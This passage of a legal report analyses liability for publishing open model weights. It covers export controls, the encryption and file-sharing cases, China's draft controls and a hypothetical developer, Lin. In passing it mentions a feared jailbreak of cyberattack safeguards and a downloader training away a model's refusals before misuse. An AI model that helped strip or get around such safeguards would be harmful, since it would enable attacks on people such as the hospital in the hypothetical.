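In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) distinguishes three branches of the American system. The Treasury Department administers sanctions, and the State Department licenses weapons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

An exporter first checks whether the item is on the Commerce Control List and, if so, under which classification number. The number and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Most unlisted items can go to most countries without one, but the exporter may still need one because of who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do.

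An export does not have to cross a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in the same office, US law generally treats this as an export to the colleague's country, called a "deemed export". Controls also continue after the first sale, so a German company that resells a controlled American machine to a buyer in India may need permission from the US government, even if no American is involved. Some goods made entirely abroad also fall under the rules because they contain enough controlled American content or because their makers used certain American technology.

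Other governments have never fully accepted that export controls follow an item abroad. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying the Soviet Union with gas pipeline equipment made under American licences. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and Washington withdrew the measure within months. The United States has still made its re-export rules much broader since then.

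A person who wilfully breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. "Wilfully" means, roughly, that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Commerce can also impose civil penalties on exporters who made an honest mistake.

Prosecutors often prove wilfulness from attempts to hide a shipment. In the server case of March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the three defendants conspired to sell buyers in China billions of dollars' worth of servers containing controlled processors. They allegedly used false documents and a pass-through company, and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors. A publisher who posts weights openly under their own name leaves no such evidence. Prosecutors would have to find other proof that the publisher knew of a licence requirement, such as a warning letter or a refused application.

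In most cases they could not get that far, because the regulations do not cover published technology and software. An item counts as published once anyone can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a public website is enough. The European Union and many other governments similarly exclude material in the public domain. Neither Lin's upload nor the stranger's download would therefore be an export offence under American law.

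The exclusion depends on how open the release is. A publisher who approves each download, or whose licence forbids users from sharing the file, might not qualify, so a cautious release could carry more risk under export law than an unrestricted one.

### The PGP investigation

Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) so that ordinary people could encrypt their email. He released it for free in 1991, while the Senate was considering a bill that called on communications companies to make messages readable to the government. A friend uploaded copies to American bulletin boards and discussion groups, and people in other countries soon had the program. Strong encryption software was then on the State Department's Munitions List, alongside missiles and tanks, and exporting it without a licence was punishable by up to ten years in prison.

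Customs agents first questioned Zimmermann in February 1993, and a federal grand jury in San Jose began to hear evidence. Zimmermann had not sent the program abroad himself, so prosecutors would have had to argue that putting it on an American network was an export, or that he was an accomplice to whoever carried it out of the country. On 11 January 1996 the US Attorney's office closed the investigation without charging anyone or explaining why. Later that year the government filled this gap in the law with a regulation that treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export, unless the person took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it.

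Export rules did not apply to books, and Zimmermann's supporters made use of this. In 1995 MIT Press published the PGP source code as a book in a typeface that scanners could read. For version 5.0 in 1997, his company printed more than 6,000 pages of code. Volunteers in Europe scanned the books, corrected the errors and compiled a working program that nobody had exported electronically. The tactic would be impractical for model weights, because a model with a trillion parameters would fill 800 million pages at four characters per number and 5,000 characters per page.

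### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes source code for several ciphers, required a licence. The department replied that it did not. When Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, the department classified it as a munition.

Karn sued, and a federal judge in Washington dismissed the case in March 1996. The judge held that the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing the classification, which left only the constitutional claims. He assumed that the First Amendment protected source code, but upheld the control because the government was regulating what the disk could do and had no interest in suppressing Karn's ideas. Such rules only have to meet a moderately demanding test, which the Supreme Court set out in a 1968 case about burning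 draft cards. An appeals court sent Karn's case back in 1997 after the rules changed, and the case produced no further ruling on free speech.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption method, Snuffle, with its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. District Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. She then held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts presume unconstitutional.

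In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel held by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing rules for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint on speech. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another, and that officials could refuse a licence under vague standards, without a firm deadline or court review. The judges said they were not deciding that all software is expressive, and they did not rule on object code, the compiled form that computers run and people rarely read. That September the full court withdrew the opinion so that it could rehear the case, but it sent the case back to the district court after the government issued new rules. The opinion therefore has no force as precedent, although software publishers like to quote it more than any other.

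Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department, which had by then taken over from the State Department, told him that he could export the printed textbook chapter containing a program but needed a licence for the electronic version. He lost in the trial court in 1998, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may still regulate what code does if the rule serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the encryption controls met that test, and returned the case to the trial court because the rules had changed again.

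*Junger* is the only one of these appeal decisions that is still binding, and only on the federal courts of Ohio, Kentucky, Michigan and Tennessee. It supports the claim that human-readable source code is speech. No appeals court decided whether the government could have convicted someone for posting a program, whether object code has the same protection as source code, or how much weight national security should carry against that protection.

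### How the conflict ended

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list. His order based the control of encryption software on what the software could do, regardless of any information it might also convey. The government still controlled electronic copies of code but not printed ones, so the lawsuits continued, now against the Commerce Department.

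American companies pressed for a larger change because foreign competitors could sell stronger encryption than they could. On 14 January 2000 Commerce allowed anyone to publish encryption source code without a licence, provided they told the government where they had posted it. Later rules extended this to the matching compiled programs and dropped the notice for most software. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who headed export administration at Commerce in those years, counts encryption among the cases where strict American controls led buyers to look elsewhere. The litigation also helped because the government risked losing in the Ninth Circuit, and the rule change spared it a final defeat.

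In 1978 the Justice Department's own lawyers advised that licensing the publication of cryptographic research was unconstitutional, but the State Department kept the licensing system for another two decades. A publisher who relies on a strong legal argument may likewise wait years for an official to accept it.

### The first control on weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, Commerce published a rule that put some model weights on the Control List for the first time, under the number 4E091. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to most of the world, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule could also apply to closed weights that a company trained abroad on controlled American chips.

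Commerce exempted published weights, judging that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since controlling them would have achieved little. This second exemption would have steadily narrowed the rule as open models improved. If open models trail closed ones by about three months, as Raschka calculated for December 2026, a closed model could fall outside the rule within that time after its release. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the rule for leaving most open-source development outside its controls.

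On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule's main requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, so nobody had to comply with it.

### The June 2026 directive

The next attempt was the letter of 12 June 2026 that led Anthropic to disable two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all users. The stated concern was a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, notes that the licence requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers.

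*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. That is right if we count only controls that took effect. The paper adds that the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The regulations allow this kind of letter. Under several rules about dangerous end uses, Commerce may tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular item without first adding the item to the Control List. Treating access as an export was more doubtful. When a person abroad types a question into Fable, the weights stay on the company's servers and only an answer leaves. Commerce had advised in 2009 that a company does not export software merely by letting foreigners use its computing power. The title of a Harvard Law Review blog post in June asked whether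 access to Fable was an export.

No court had to decide the question, because Commerce lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody believes the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere, and within days rivals were advertising open models as free from the risk of such controls. But the letter had some success as a bargaining tool, since the government obtained a concession from Anthropic in under a month.

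The same letter would have had much less effect on a publisher of weights. Anthropic could shut off two models in an evening because it ran them on its own or its partners' computers. Once weights are public, Commerce has no jurisdiction over them under the present rules, and the publisher cannot shut them off.

### Where controls can still work

Khawam argued in September 2026 that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Under current American law, the clearest chokepoints come before publication, when the Commerce Department can restrict the chips a developer trains on and control the weights themselves. After release, it could try to regulate the rented computers that run the largest models. Adding a publisher such as Moonshot to the Entity List would limit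 what Americans may send to the company, but users could still download its models.

Commerce could also narrow the published exclusion, as it has done for some gun files. In 2013 the State Department ordered Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down plans for a 3D-printable plastic pistol, which people had already downloaded about 100,000 times. After a lawsuit, responsibility for such files moved from State to Commerce. In 2020 Commerce adopted a rule that keeps files under export control, even when somebody posts them online, if they are ready to load into a printer or machine tool to make a gun's frame or receiver.

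Officials could easily write a similar exception for weights by setting a threshold for computing power or hacking ability and declaring that models above it remain under export controls even if published. Congress would not need to act, and Cremean finds that courts usually defer to the agencies on export decisions. Publishing a model above the threshold without a licence could then be a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

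According to an analysis in Just Security, export controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers are, which would destroy open access. The controls would also do little about misuse inside the United States. A licence that names approved recipients cannot cover a file that anybody may copy, so in practice a licence requirement would be close to a ban on publishing.

Such a ban would apply most firmly to American developers and to hosts. Lin would come under it only if the weights were subject to American rules. That could happen if Lin had built on a controlled American model or trained on controlled American chips, and Commerce had written a rule covering weights made that way. If B is the United States, each download from the site to a foreign user would also be an export from American territory. The host would be easier to prosecute, because it is within reach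 and could block the file.

### Are weights speech?

An American publisher charged under such a rule would invoke the First Amendment. The encryption cases only partly support this defense, because the judges relied on the fact that programmers read source code. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) considers weights different because people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) takes a similar view, treating model algorithms as probably protected and weights as probably not.

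An article in Lawfare takes the opposite view of language models, arguing that they have a clear claim to be pure speech because developers make them out of human expression and they model expressive activity. Any law that restricts pure speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The article concedes that the point is contestable and that the government could still regulate AI systems.

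Another Lawfare article, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, answers part of this argument. It argues that a chatbot's output is hard to understand as one person's message to another, because the chatbot can give an opinion that its user and everyone at its developer would reject. The article does not conclude that weights are wholly outside the First Amendment.

Rozenshtein's view seems stronger for a bare file of numbers. Researchers do study weights to learn how a model works, and some publish them as part of a scientific argument, but most downloaders want to run the model. The origin of the training data is also weak support for the pure-speech view, since a machine built from books is still a machine. The dispute may matter less than it seems, though, because a court that accepted weights as speech could still follow *Junger* and apply intermediate scrutiny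 to a licensing rule that regulates their function. The government would then have a fair chance of defending a narrow rule about models with proven hacking ability, but a poor chance of defending one that covered every large model.

Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though he considers it unclear whether weights are speech. The protections that courts usually require come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Officials must decide within a short fixed period, the applicant must be able to get a prompt court ruling, and the government must prove that it may forbid the release. The Ninth Circuit panel in Bernstein's case found that the encryption rules did not meet this standard.

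Under Vagle's proposal, a licensing law would survive even if judges later held that weights are speech. But a short deadline and a public hearing would be awkward for regulators, because testing an advanced model for dangerous abilities takes time and the evidence of danger may be secret. Current export practice is far from what Vagle proposes. For example, the June letter to Anthropic, which concerned access rather than publication, took effect at once without a judge's approval.

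A foreign publisher has a weaker First Amendment defence. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Supreme Court stated that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. Lin published from State A, so American prosecutors could argue that the First Amendment did not protect the upload, even if Lin later stood trial in New York. American users could claim a right to receive the model, as the Court recognised for foreign mail in 1965, but that right might not give Lin a defence. In May 2024 the High Court in London let Julian Assange appeal against extradition to the United States because it was not satisfied that he could rely on the First Amendment at trial on the same terms as an American citizen.

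The speech question also matters less to a charge of complicity. Vagle's protections concern permission before publication, while an accomplice is punished afterwards for helping with a particular crime. American courts have long allowed convictions for crimes committed through words, such as fraud or telling an accomplice how to open a safe. Lin's best defence to that charge is still that prosecutors would have to prove the required mental state.

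### China's draft controls

China has moved closer than the United States to treating publication as an export. In early July 2026, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) carried a report that officials had discussed new export limits and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 17 July, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and that AI must remain secure and controllable. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warned in August against considering only Xi's support for open source, and judged that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

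On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published a formal proposal to add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters of the listed technologies had to start registering immediately, before any revised catalogue took effect.

*商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes a draft revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft would prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that non-state groups could use the malware technology against critical infrastructure. The restricted list also includes models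 with more than two trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

Open models get favourable treatment. The controls do not cover technology that developers have already published. Developers need a licence to publish restricted technology in future, but the government would grant it automatically and almost at once. The spokesperson also set out which other ways of selling AI abroad would count as exports.

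| What the developer does | United States, late 2026 | China's October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes new weights | Outside the rules | Automatic licence, if the technology is restricted |
| Leaves earlier weights online | Outside the rules | Outside the rules |
| Lets foreigners use a model on its own servers | Normally not an export, though Commerce treated it as one in June | Not a technology export |
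| Installs a private model on a foreign customer's servers | An export, though most models need no licence | An export; a restricted model needs a licence |

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a 22 October report by a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas. Registration gave officials a record of each release, but it opened no new market, since people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro the following month, while the interim rule was in force, which suggests that Beijing was not using registration to stop open releases.

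Even with an automatic licensing system, publishers need permission to export. Under China's existing regulations on trade in technology, exporting restricted technology without permission can lead to prosecution, for example for smuggling or running an illegal business. Officials could also make the automatic licence discretionary without building a new system. American publishers do not face this risk under the present exclusion because they do not need permission to post.

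If State A adopted China's draft and Lin released a restricted model without applying for approval, A could prosecute Lin at home for an offence unrelated to the hospital. This might also help D extradite Lin for an unlicensed release, because D's request could now meet the double criminality rule. But if Lin had applied and A had automatically approved the release, the upload would be lawful in A and Lin could show the court the government's approval.

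## File-sharing cases and the liability of software authors

Export law concerns the transfer of a file, regardless of how people later use it. In the file-sharing cases, prosecutors had to connect a program's author or a website's operator to crimes that users committed. They failed against authors in Japan and Norway but succeeded against the operators of the Pirate Bay in Sweden. In the United States, the leading cases were civil suits by film studios and record companies.

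### Winny

Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, put the first version of Winny on his website on 6 May 2002. Winny was a free program that let people exchange files directly between their computers and hid the sender's identity. Kaneko wanted to find out whether a network could be both anonymous and efficient. He posted a notice asking users not to exchange illegal files. In 2003 he began work on Winny 2, which he intended for large discussion boards, although it shared files in almost the same way.

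In September 2003, one man used Winny 2 to offer 25 video games to the public and another used it to offer two films. Kyoto police arrested both men that November and arrested Kaneko, Winny's developer, on 10 May 2004, according to *Winny Trial "Copyright Infringement Aid Case"*. Prosecutors charged Kaneko as an accessory to the two men's copyright offences.

The Kyoto District Court convicted Kaneko in December 2006 and fined him 1.5 million yen. It accepted that the technology was neutral, but held that an author's liability depends on how people use a program and what the author knows about that use. *Supreme Court Decision on the 'Winny' Case* (Shimada, 2012) reports that the judges found that copyright covered more than 90% of the files people exchanged with such software. The Osaka High Court acquitted Kaneko in October 2009. It held that an author is liable only for recommending a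 program solely or mainly for illegal use, and it put Winny's infringing use at about 40%.

In December 2011 the Supreme Court of Japan (2011) upheld the acquittal by four votes to one but rejected the High Court's test. Japanese law treats people as accessories if they make another person's crime easier while perceiving and accepting that they are doing so, and the judges saw no reason to also require a recommendation. But they worried that this rule would discourage software development, since an author can foresee some misuse of almost any program, so they limited an author's liability to two situations.

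1. The author releases the program while perceiving and accepting a specific and immediate risk of infringement, and that infringement takes place.
2. It is highly probable that a wide range of users will infringe, too many to tolerate as exceptional. The author perceives and accepts this, and a user does infringe.

Kaneko had known of no specific and immediate risk. On the second situation, the judges accepted that roughly 40% of the files on the network were copyrighted works exchanged without permission. They thought widespread infringement was highly probable because the program was so convenient for it and free to everyone. But they were not convinced that Kaneko had realised this. He knew that infringing use was growing, had read magazine articles about it, and had downloaded many such files himself, but the articles were unreliable and nobody had accurate figures at the time. He had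 also repeatedly warned users, and the judges thought he was mainly interested in the technology.

Justice Takehiko Otani accepted the majority's test but dissented on the evidence. He thought Kaneko must have known how widespread the misuse was, and that his warnings showed he had foreseen it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue much the same about licence clauses. The majority's view of the warnings seems fairer, but its reasoning favours authors who avoid finding out how people use their programs. If Kaneko had commissioned a survey and kept releasing new versions, he would probably have lost.

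Otani also thought the authorities had acted too hastily. They investigated before any rights holder had complained to Kaneko and before officials had given software authors a general warning. Kaneko made no profit and quickly closed his website when the police advised him to. Otani would have considered these facts in sentencing. Kaneko had been a suspect or defendant for more than seven years when the case ended, and he died in 2013.

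South Korea's Supreme Court took a stricter view in December 2007, when it overturned the acquittal of the founders of Soribada, a music-sharing service. It applied the conscious-risk standard and held that an accomplice need not know who would infringe, or when. But the founders ran servers that connected their users, as well as writing the software.

### DeCSS

Jon Johansen was 15 when he published DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs, in October 1999. Film companies encrypted their discs with a system called CSS, and only players licensed by the DVD Copy Control Association, an American body, were supposed to read them. No licensed player existed for Linux, the open-source operating system. An online acquaintance, "the nomad", had worked out the decryption method from a commercial player. Johansen added an interface that people without technical knowledge could use.

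The association and the Motion Picture Association complained to Økokrim, Norway's economic crime unit, which opened an investigation in January 2000. Prosecutors charged Johansen under a law against breaking into protected data and asked for a 90-day suspended sentence. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, and the Borgarting Appellate Court unanimously upheld the acquittal that December (*The Norwegian DVD case*, 2003).

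Johansen had bought his films. The judges held that Norwegian copyright law let buyers make private copies, and that film companies could not take this right away with small print on the cover. The prosecutors also argued that he had helped other people break the law. They had no evidence that anyone had used DeCSS on illegally acquired films, so the judges found no crime that he could have assisted.

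The court then considered whether publishing the program was an attempt to assist. It relied on a Norwegian scholar's comparison with weapons and medicines, whose makers and sellers are not criminally liable merely because a buyer might misuse the goods. Johansen wanted a Linux player, and his chat logs showed that he disliked piracy. Piracy was also impractical in 1999, when an uncompressed film took about 12 days to send over a fast telephone line. A publisher of weights could make a similar argument if few people owned the hardware to run the model when it came out. The argument would weaken with each later release as hardware became cheaper.

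Prosecutors let the deadline for a further appeal pass, as The IPKat's *No further appeal against acquittal* (2004) reported. American courts took the opposite view of the same program, DeCSS. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order barring a hacker magazine from posting it, because a 1998 law banned tools for getting around copy protection. Norway adopted its own ban in 2005, so Johansen might have lost if he had been tried a few years later.

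The film industry could complain about Johansen to the police where he lived, so it did not need to ask another state to claim jurisdiction over him. The hospital in D could likewise complain to State A about Lin if the release was a crime there.

American prosecutors also lost their case against ElcomSoft, the Russian e-book software company. A California jury cleared it in December 2002, a month before the Oslo acquittal. The jurors reportedly thought its program was illegal but doubted that the company had known this.

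### The Pirate Bay

Users of The Pirate Bay uploaded torrent files, which a computer uses to find and assemble the pieces of a larger file, and the site's tracker connected people who wanted the same file. The site did not store the films or music that its users shared. In January 2008 Swedish prosecutors charged four men with complicity in the users' copyright offences.

The Stockholm District Court convicted the defendants in April 2009 and sentenced each to a year in prison. They had denied knowing about the particular files in the indictment. The court found that they must have known the site contained links to copyrighted works, that they had ignored requests to remove them, and that they were at least indifferent to the infringement. Swedish law punishes anyone who furthers a crime "by advice or deed", and Swedish courts treat indifference to a known risk as a form of intent.

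In November 2010 the appeal court judged each man by his own actions. Fredrik Neij, who had programmed the site and helped to run it every day, was sentenced to ten months in prison. Peter Sunde, who had collected debts from two advertisers, helped to arrange an advertising contract, and worked on the tracker and database, was sentenced to eight. The court also raised the defendants' joint damages to about €5 million.

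Neij and Sunde complained that the convictions violated their freedom of expression. In *Neij and Sunde Kolmisoppi v. Sweden* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Article 10 of the European Convention protected their activity, because the article covers the means of sharing information as well as its content. The article applies whether or not the person makes a profit. The court therefore treated the convictions as an interference that Sweden had to justify.

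The court readily found a justification. Sweden had to balance expression against the property rights of copyright holders, which the convention also protects, and states have wide discretion when two protected rights conflict. Sweden's discretion was wider still because the convention gives films and games less protection than political debate. The court considered the sentences proportionate, mainly because the two men had ignored the removal requests, and declared the complaint inadmissible as manifestly ill-founded.

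If D belonged to the convention, Lin could probably claim Article 10 protection without proving that weights are speech. But the balancing would be harder for Lin than for Neij and Sunde, because D would be protecting patients' lives rather than film revenue. Lin's strongest argument would be about proportionality, since nobody had asked Lin to remove anything.

### Grokster and Cox

The American companies Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing programs much like Winny and earned money from advertisements. Film studios and record companies sued them, but two lower courts ruled for Grokster and StreamCast because the software had lawful uses. The courts relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision that protected Sony, the maker of the Betamax video recorder, for the same reason.

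The Supreme Court unanimously set those rulings aside in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd.* (2005). It held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use for infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps, is liable for the resulting infringement by users. The justices stressed three pieces of evidence. Both companies had courted former users of Napster, a music-sharing service that the courts were shutting down. Neither had tried to filter out infringing files, and both earned more from advertising as people used the software more.

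The last two facts counted only because the first was so strong. The court said that neither advertising income nor a failure to prevent infringement would be enough on its own to prove unlawful intent. Ordinary technical support and updates do not create liability, but the companies had gone further by answering emails from users who wanted help playing copyrighted films.

A statistician working for the studios found that nearly 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted. Six justices split three to three over whether the remaining files could protect the companies under the Sony decision. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's group found too little evidence of lawful use, while Justice Stephen Breyer's group thought about 10% was enough if lawful use was likely to grow, noting that a similar share had sufficed for the Betamax. Japanese judges, by contrast, thought that 40% infringing use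 could make a program's author an accessory.

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled on the case of an internet provider that had received 163,148 notices from a monitoring company over about two years, each identifying a connection used for infringement. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had ordered Cox to pay $1 billion.

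All nine justices ruled for Cox in March 2026. Seven of them held that a copyright owner can prove the necessary intent only by showing that the supplier encouraged infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing that customers will infringe is not enough. Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard that made suppliers liable if they knew of infringement and materially contributed to it.

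Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but not the rule. Sotomayor objected that the rule would let a provider knowingly sell a connection to a customer whom a competitor had cut off for piracy. She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting, under which Cox still won because the notices it received identified connections rather than people. That would help Lin even more, since a host's download log may show only an account name or an internet address.

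Courts elsewhere hold intermediaries to stricter standards. In November 2025 the Tokyo District Court ordered the American company Cloudflare to pay damages to Japanese publishers for carrying pirate manga sites (reviewed by the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, 2026).

### Civil and criminal standards

An American claimant in a civil suit has to show only that its case is more likely true than not, and it can sue a company over the combined conduct of many employees. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and, when charging an individual, must connect the crime to that person. In the Pirate Bay appeal, for example, the judges rejected the trial court's approach of holding the four men collectively responsible, and the sentences then differed.

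*Grokster* and *Cox* are copyright cases, so they would not bind an American judge hearing a hacking charge. But federal criminal law usually requires similar proof of purpose to convict an accomplice. A prosecutor with only the kind of evidence that failed against Cox would almost certainly lose. Marketing like Grokster's would be strong evidence, though prosecutors would have to show who approved it.

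A criminal standard in one country can still be easier to meet than a civil standard in another. An author who knows of widespread infringement, accepts it and releases the program anyway commits a crime under the Winny test, while an American company with the same knowledge does not owe damages under *Cox*, provided its product has substantial lawful uses.

### Facts that separated the outcomes

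Four facts recur in the judgments, although no court treated them as a checklist.

| Case | Outcome | Encouragement | Knowledge of specific crimes | Profit from misuse | Continuing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winny | Acquittal | None; Kaneko warned users | None | None | Over new versions, not the network |
| DeCSS | Acquittal | None | None | None | Over new versions only |
| Pirate Bay | Prison and damages | The site was built for sharing, and many users infringed | Removal requests, which the men ignored | Advertising | Full control of the site and tracker |
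| Grokster | Court allowed civil claim to proceed | Marketing to Napster users | Lists of 8 million files | Advertising | The companies could have tried filters |
| Cox | No civil liability | None; Cox warned users | Notices about connections, not people | Ordinary subscriptions | Cox could cut off a connection |

Encouragement matters most in the American cases. Like the Pirate Bay's operators, Cox received notices, earned income and had control, but it won because it had not encouraged anyone to infringe. In Sweden, the operators' indifference to the requests they received was enough for liability because they could have removed the files. Japan's Supreme Court put most weight on how widespread the misuse was and whether the software's author realised it.

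Profit seems to matter least. ElcomSoft sold its program and was acquitted, while a Japanese trial court convicted Kaneko, who earned nothing. Advertising income helped prove intent against Grokster because it grew with infringement, and Sunde's work with advertisers showed that he had helped run the site. Fees from lawful customers would be much weaker evidence.

### Scoring two releases

The table compares an ordinary release like Lin's with a model marketed for misuse on each of these facts. The second column covers a hypothetical developer who trains a model on attack methods, advertises it on criminal forums and sells copies of the weights.

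| Fact | Lin's general-purpose release | Model marketed for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | None | Clear, from the advertisements |
| Knowledge of specific crimes | None, unless someone warned Lin | Likely, if buyers describe their plans |
| Profit from misuse | None | Direct |
| Continuing control | Over the page and later versions only | None over copies already sold |
| Share of users who commit crimes | Probably tiny | Probably most |

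Every row favors Lin except control, which is mixed. Under the Winny test, unlawful uses of a general-purpose model would almost certainly remain exceptional, so prosecutors would have to rely on the first situation and prove that Lin knew of a specific and immediate risk, such as a gang waiting for the model.

The seller of the second model would probably be liable in all these countries if a buyer committed a crime with it. An American prosecutor would still do better to rely on the advertisements than on the model itself. Even a model trained on attack methods could help a security team, so the seller could argue that it has substantial lawful uses.

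Some publishers fall between these two. A developer might advertise an ordinary model as "uncensored" because customers dislike refusals. Many of those customers want to write fiction or test their own systems, so the word is weaker evidence of intent than Grokster's appeal to Napster users, but a prosecutor would certainly quote it. Prosecutors could also choose which release to charge. The charges against Kaneko covered the versions from September 2003, by which time he knew that infringement was growing.

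### Where the comparison fails

The Japanese test depends on the share of users who infringe. This works for copyright, where each extra illegal copy does a little more harm, but it works poorly for dangerous models. If one downloader in 100,000 used a model to attack a hospital, a million downloads would lead to about ten attacks, even though 99.999% of users had not done so. D's judges could reasonably hold that the tolerable share falls as the harm becomes more serious. Otani's dissent offers some support, since he also considered the chance that any one of an unlimited number of users would infringe.

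Researchers estimated infringement on Winny by sampling the files passing through its network, but nobody can measure the rate of misuse for open-weight models. People run downloaded models privately, so a host can count downloads but cannot tell what anyone did with them. This would help the defence in a Japanese-style trial, because prosecutors would have to rely on forum posts and police records to prove a high probability of widespread misuse.

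The Pirate Bay's operators also had a kind of control that a publisher of weights lacks after release. They could have deleted a link on the day they received a complaint, and the Swedish courts treated their refusal as evidence of indifference. A publisher's indifference would show earlier, in its decisions about what to test for and which data to leave out. A prosecutor could therefore treat a reckless upload much as the Swedish courts treated ignored requests, though no court in these cases had to go that far.

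Lin also has a defence that Kaneko lacked, because the stranger first had to train away the model's refusals, whereas Winny's users ran the program as Kaneko had published it.

Kaneko, Johansen and the Pirate Bay's operators all faced trial in the country where they had worked on the program or site. American prosecutors pursued people abroad, including Megaupload's operators, Hew Griffiths and Richard O'Dwyer, but those disputes were largely about extradition. The Winny judges never had to decide which users' misuse counted. If D adopted their test, its courts would have to choose between counting misuse by everyone who downloaded Lin's model and counting only misuse that affected D, and an author in another country would know little about either.

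## Darknet markets, privacy tools and platforms run from abroad

Prosecutors in the United States and Europe have often charged people in other countries over online services that criminals used. Defendants in the older cases ran the service from day to day, but in some recent cases the defendant had written software that worked largely without him. These recent cases are closer to Lin's situation, and courts have disagreed about them.

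### Silk Road and AlphaBay

Ross Ulbricht, an American, opened Silk Road in 2011 as an online market where people could buy illegal drugs with bitcoin. Customers reached it through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The site held each payment until the goods arrived, and Ulbricht settled disputes and took a commission on every sale. FBI agents arrested him in a San Francisco public library in October 2013 while he was logged in as the site's administrator.

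Ulbricht argued before trial that he had only provided a website where other people traded. Judge Katherine Forrest let the case proceed in 2014 because prosecutors alleged that he had designed the site for illegal sales and run it for profit. A jury convicted him on all seven counts, which included drug trafficking, leading a continuing criminal enterprise, and conspiracies to launder money and hack computers. He received a life sentence in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

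Ulbricht worked in the United States, so his case raised no difficult question of territory, although the site's main server was in Iceland. Some of his staff worked only from abroad. Gary Davis, an Irishman, handled customer support from Ireland, and Roger Thomas Clark, a Canadian whom police arrested in Thailand, advised Ulbricht on security. Both pleaded guilty in New York, where judges sentenced Davis to six and a half years in prison and Clark to 20. Prosecutors relied on conspiracy law. In *Ford v. United States* (1927), a liquor-smuggling case, the Supreme Court had allowed the trial of people who conspired from outside the country because their partners acted inside it. Lin made no agreement with the stranger, so D's prosecutors could not use this approach.

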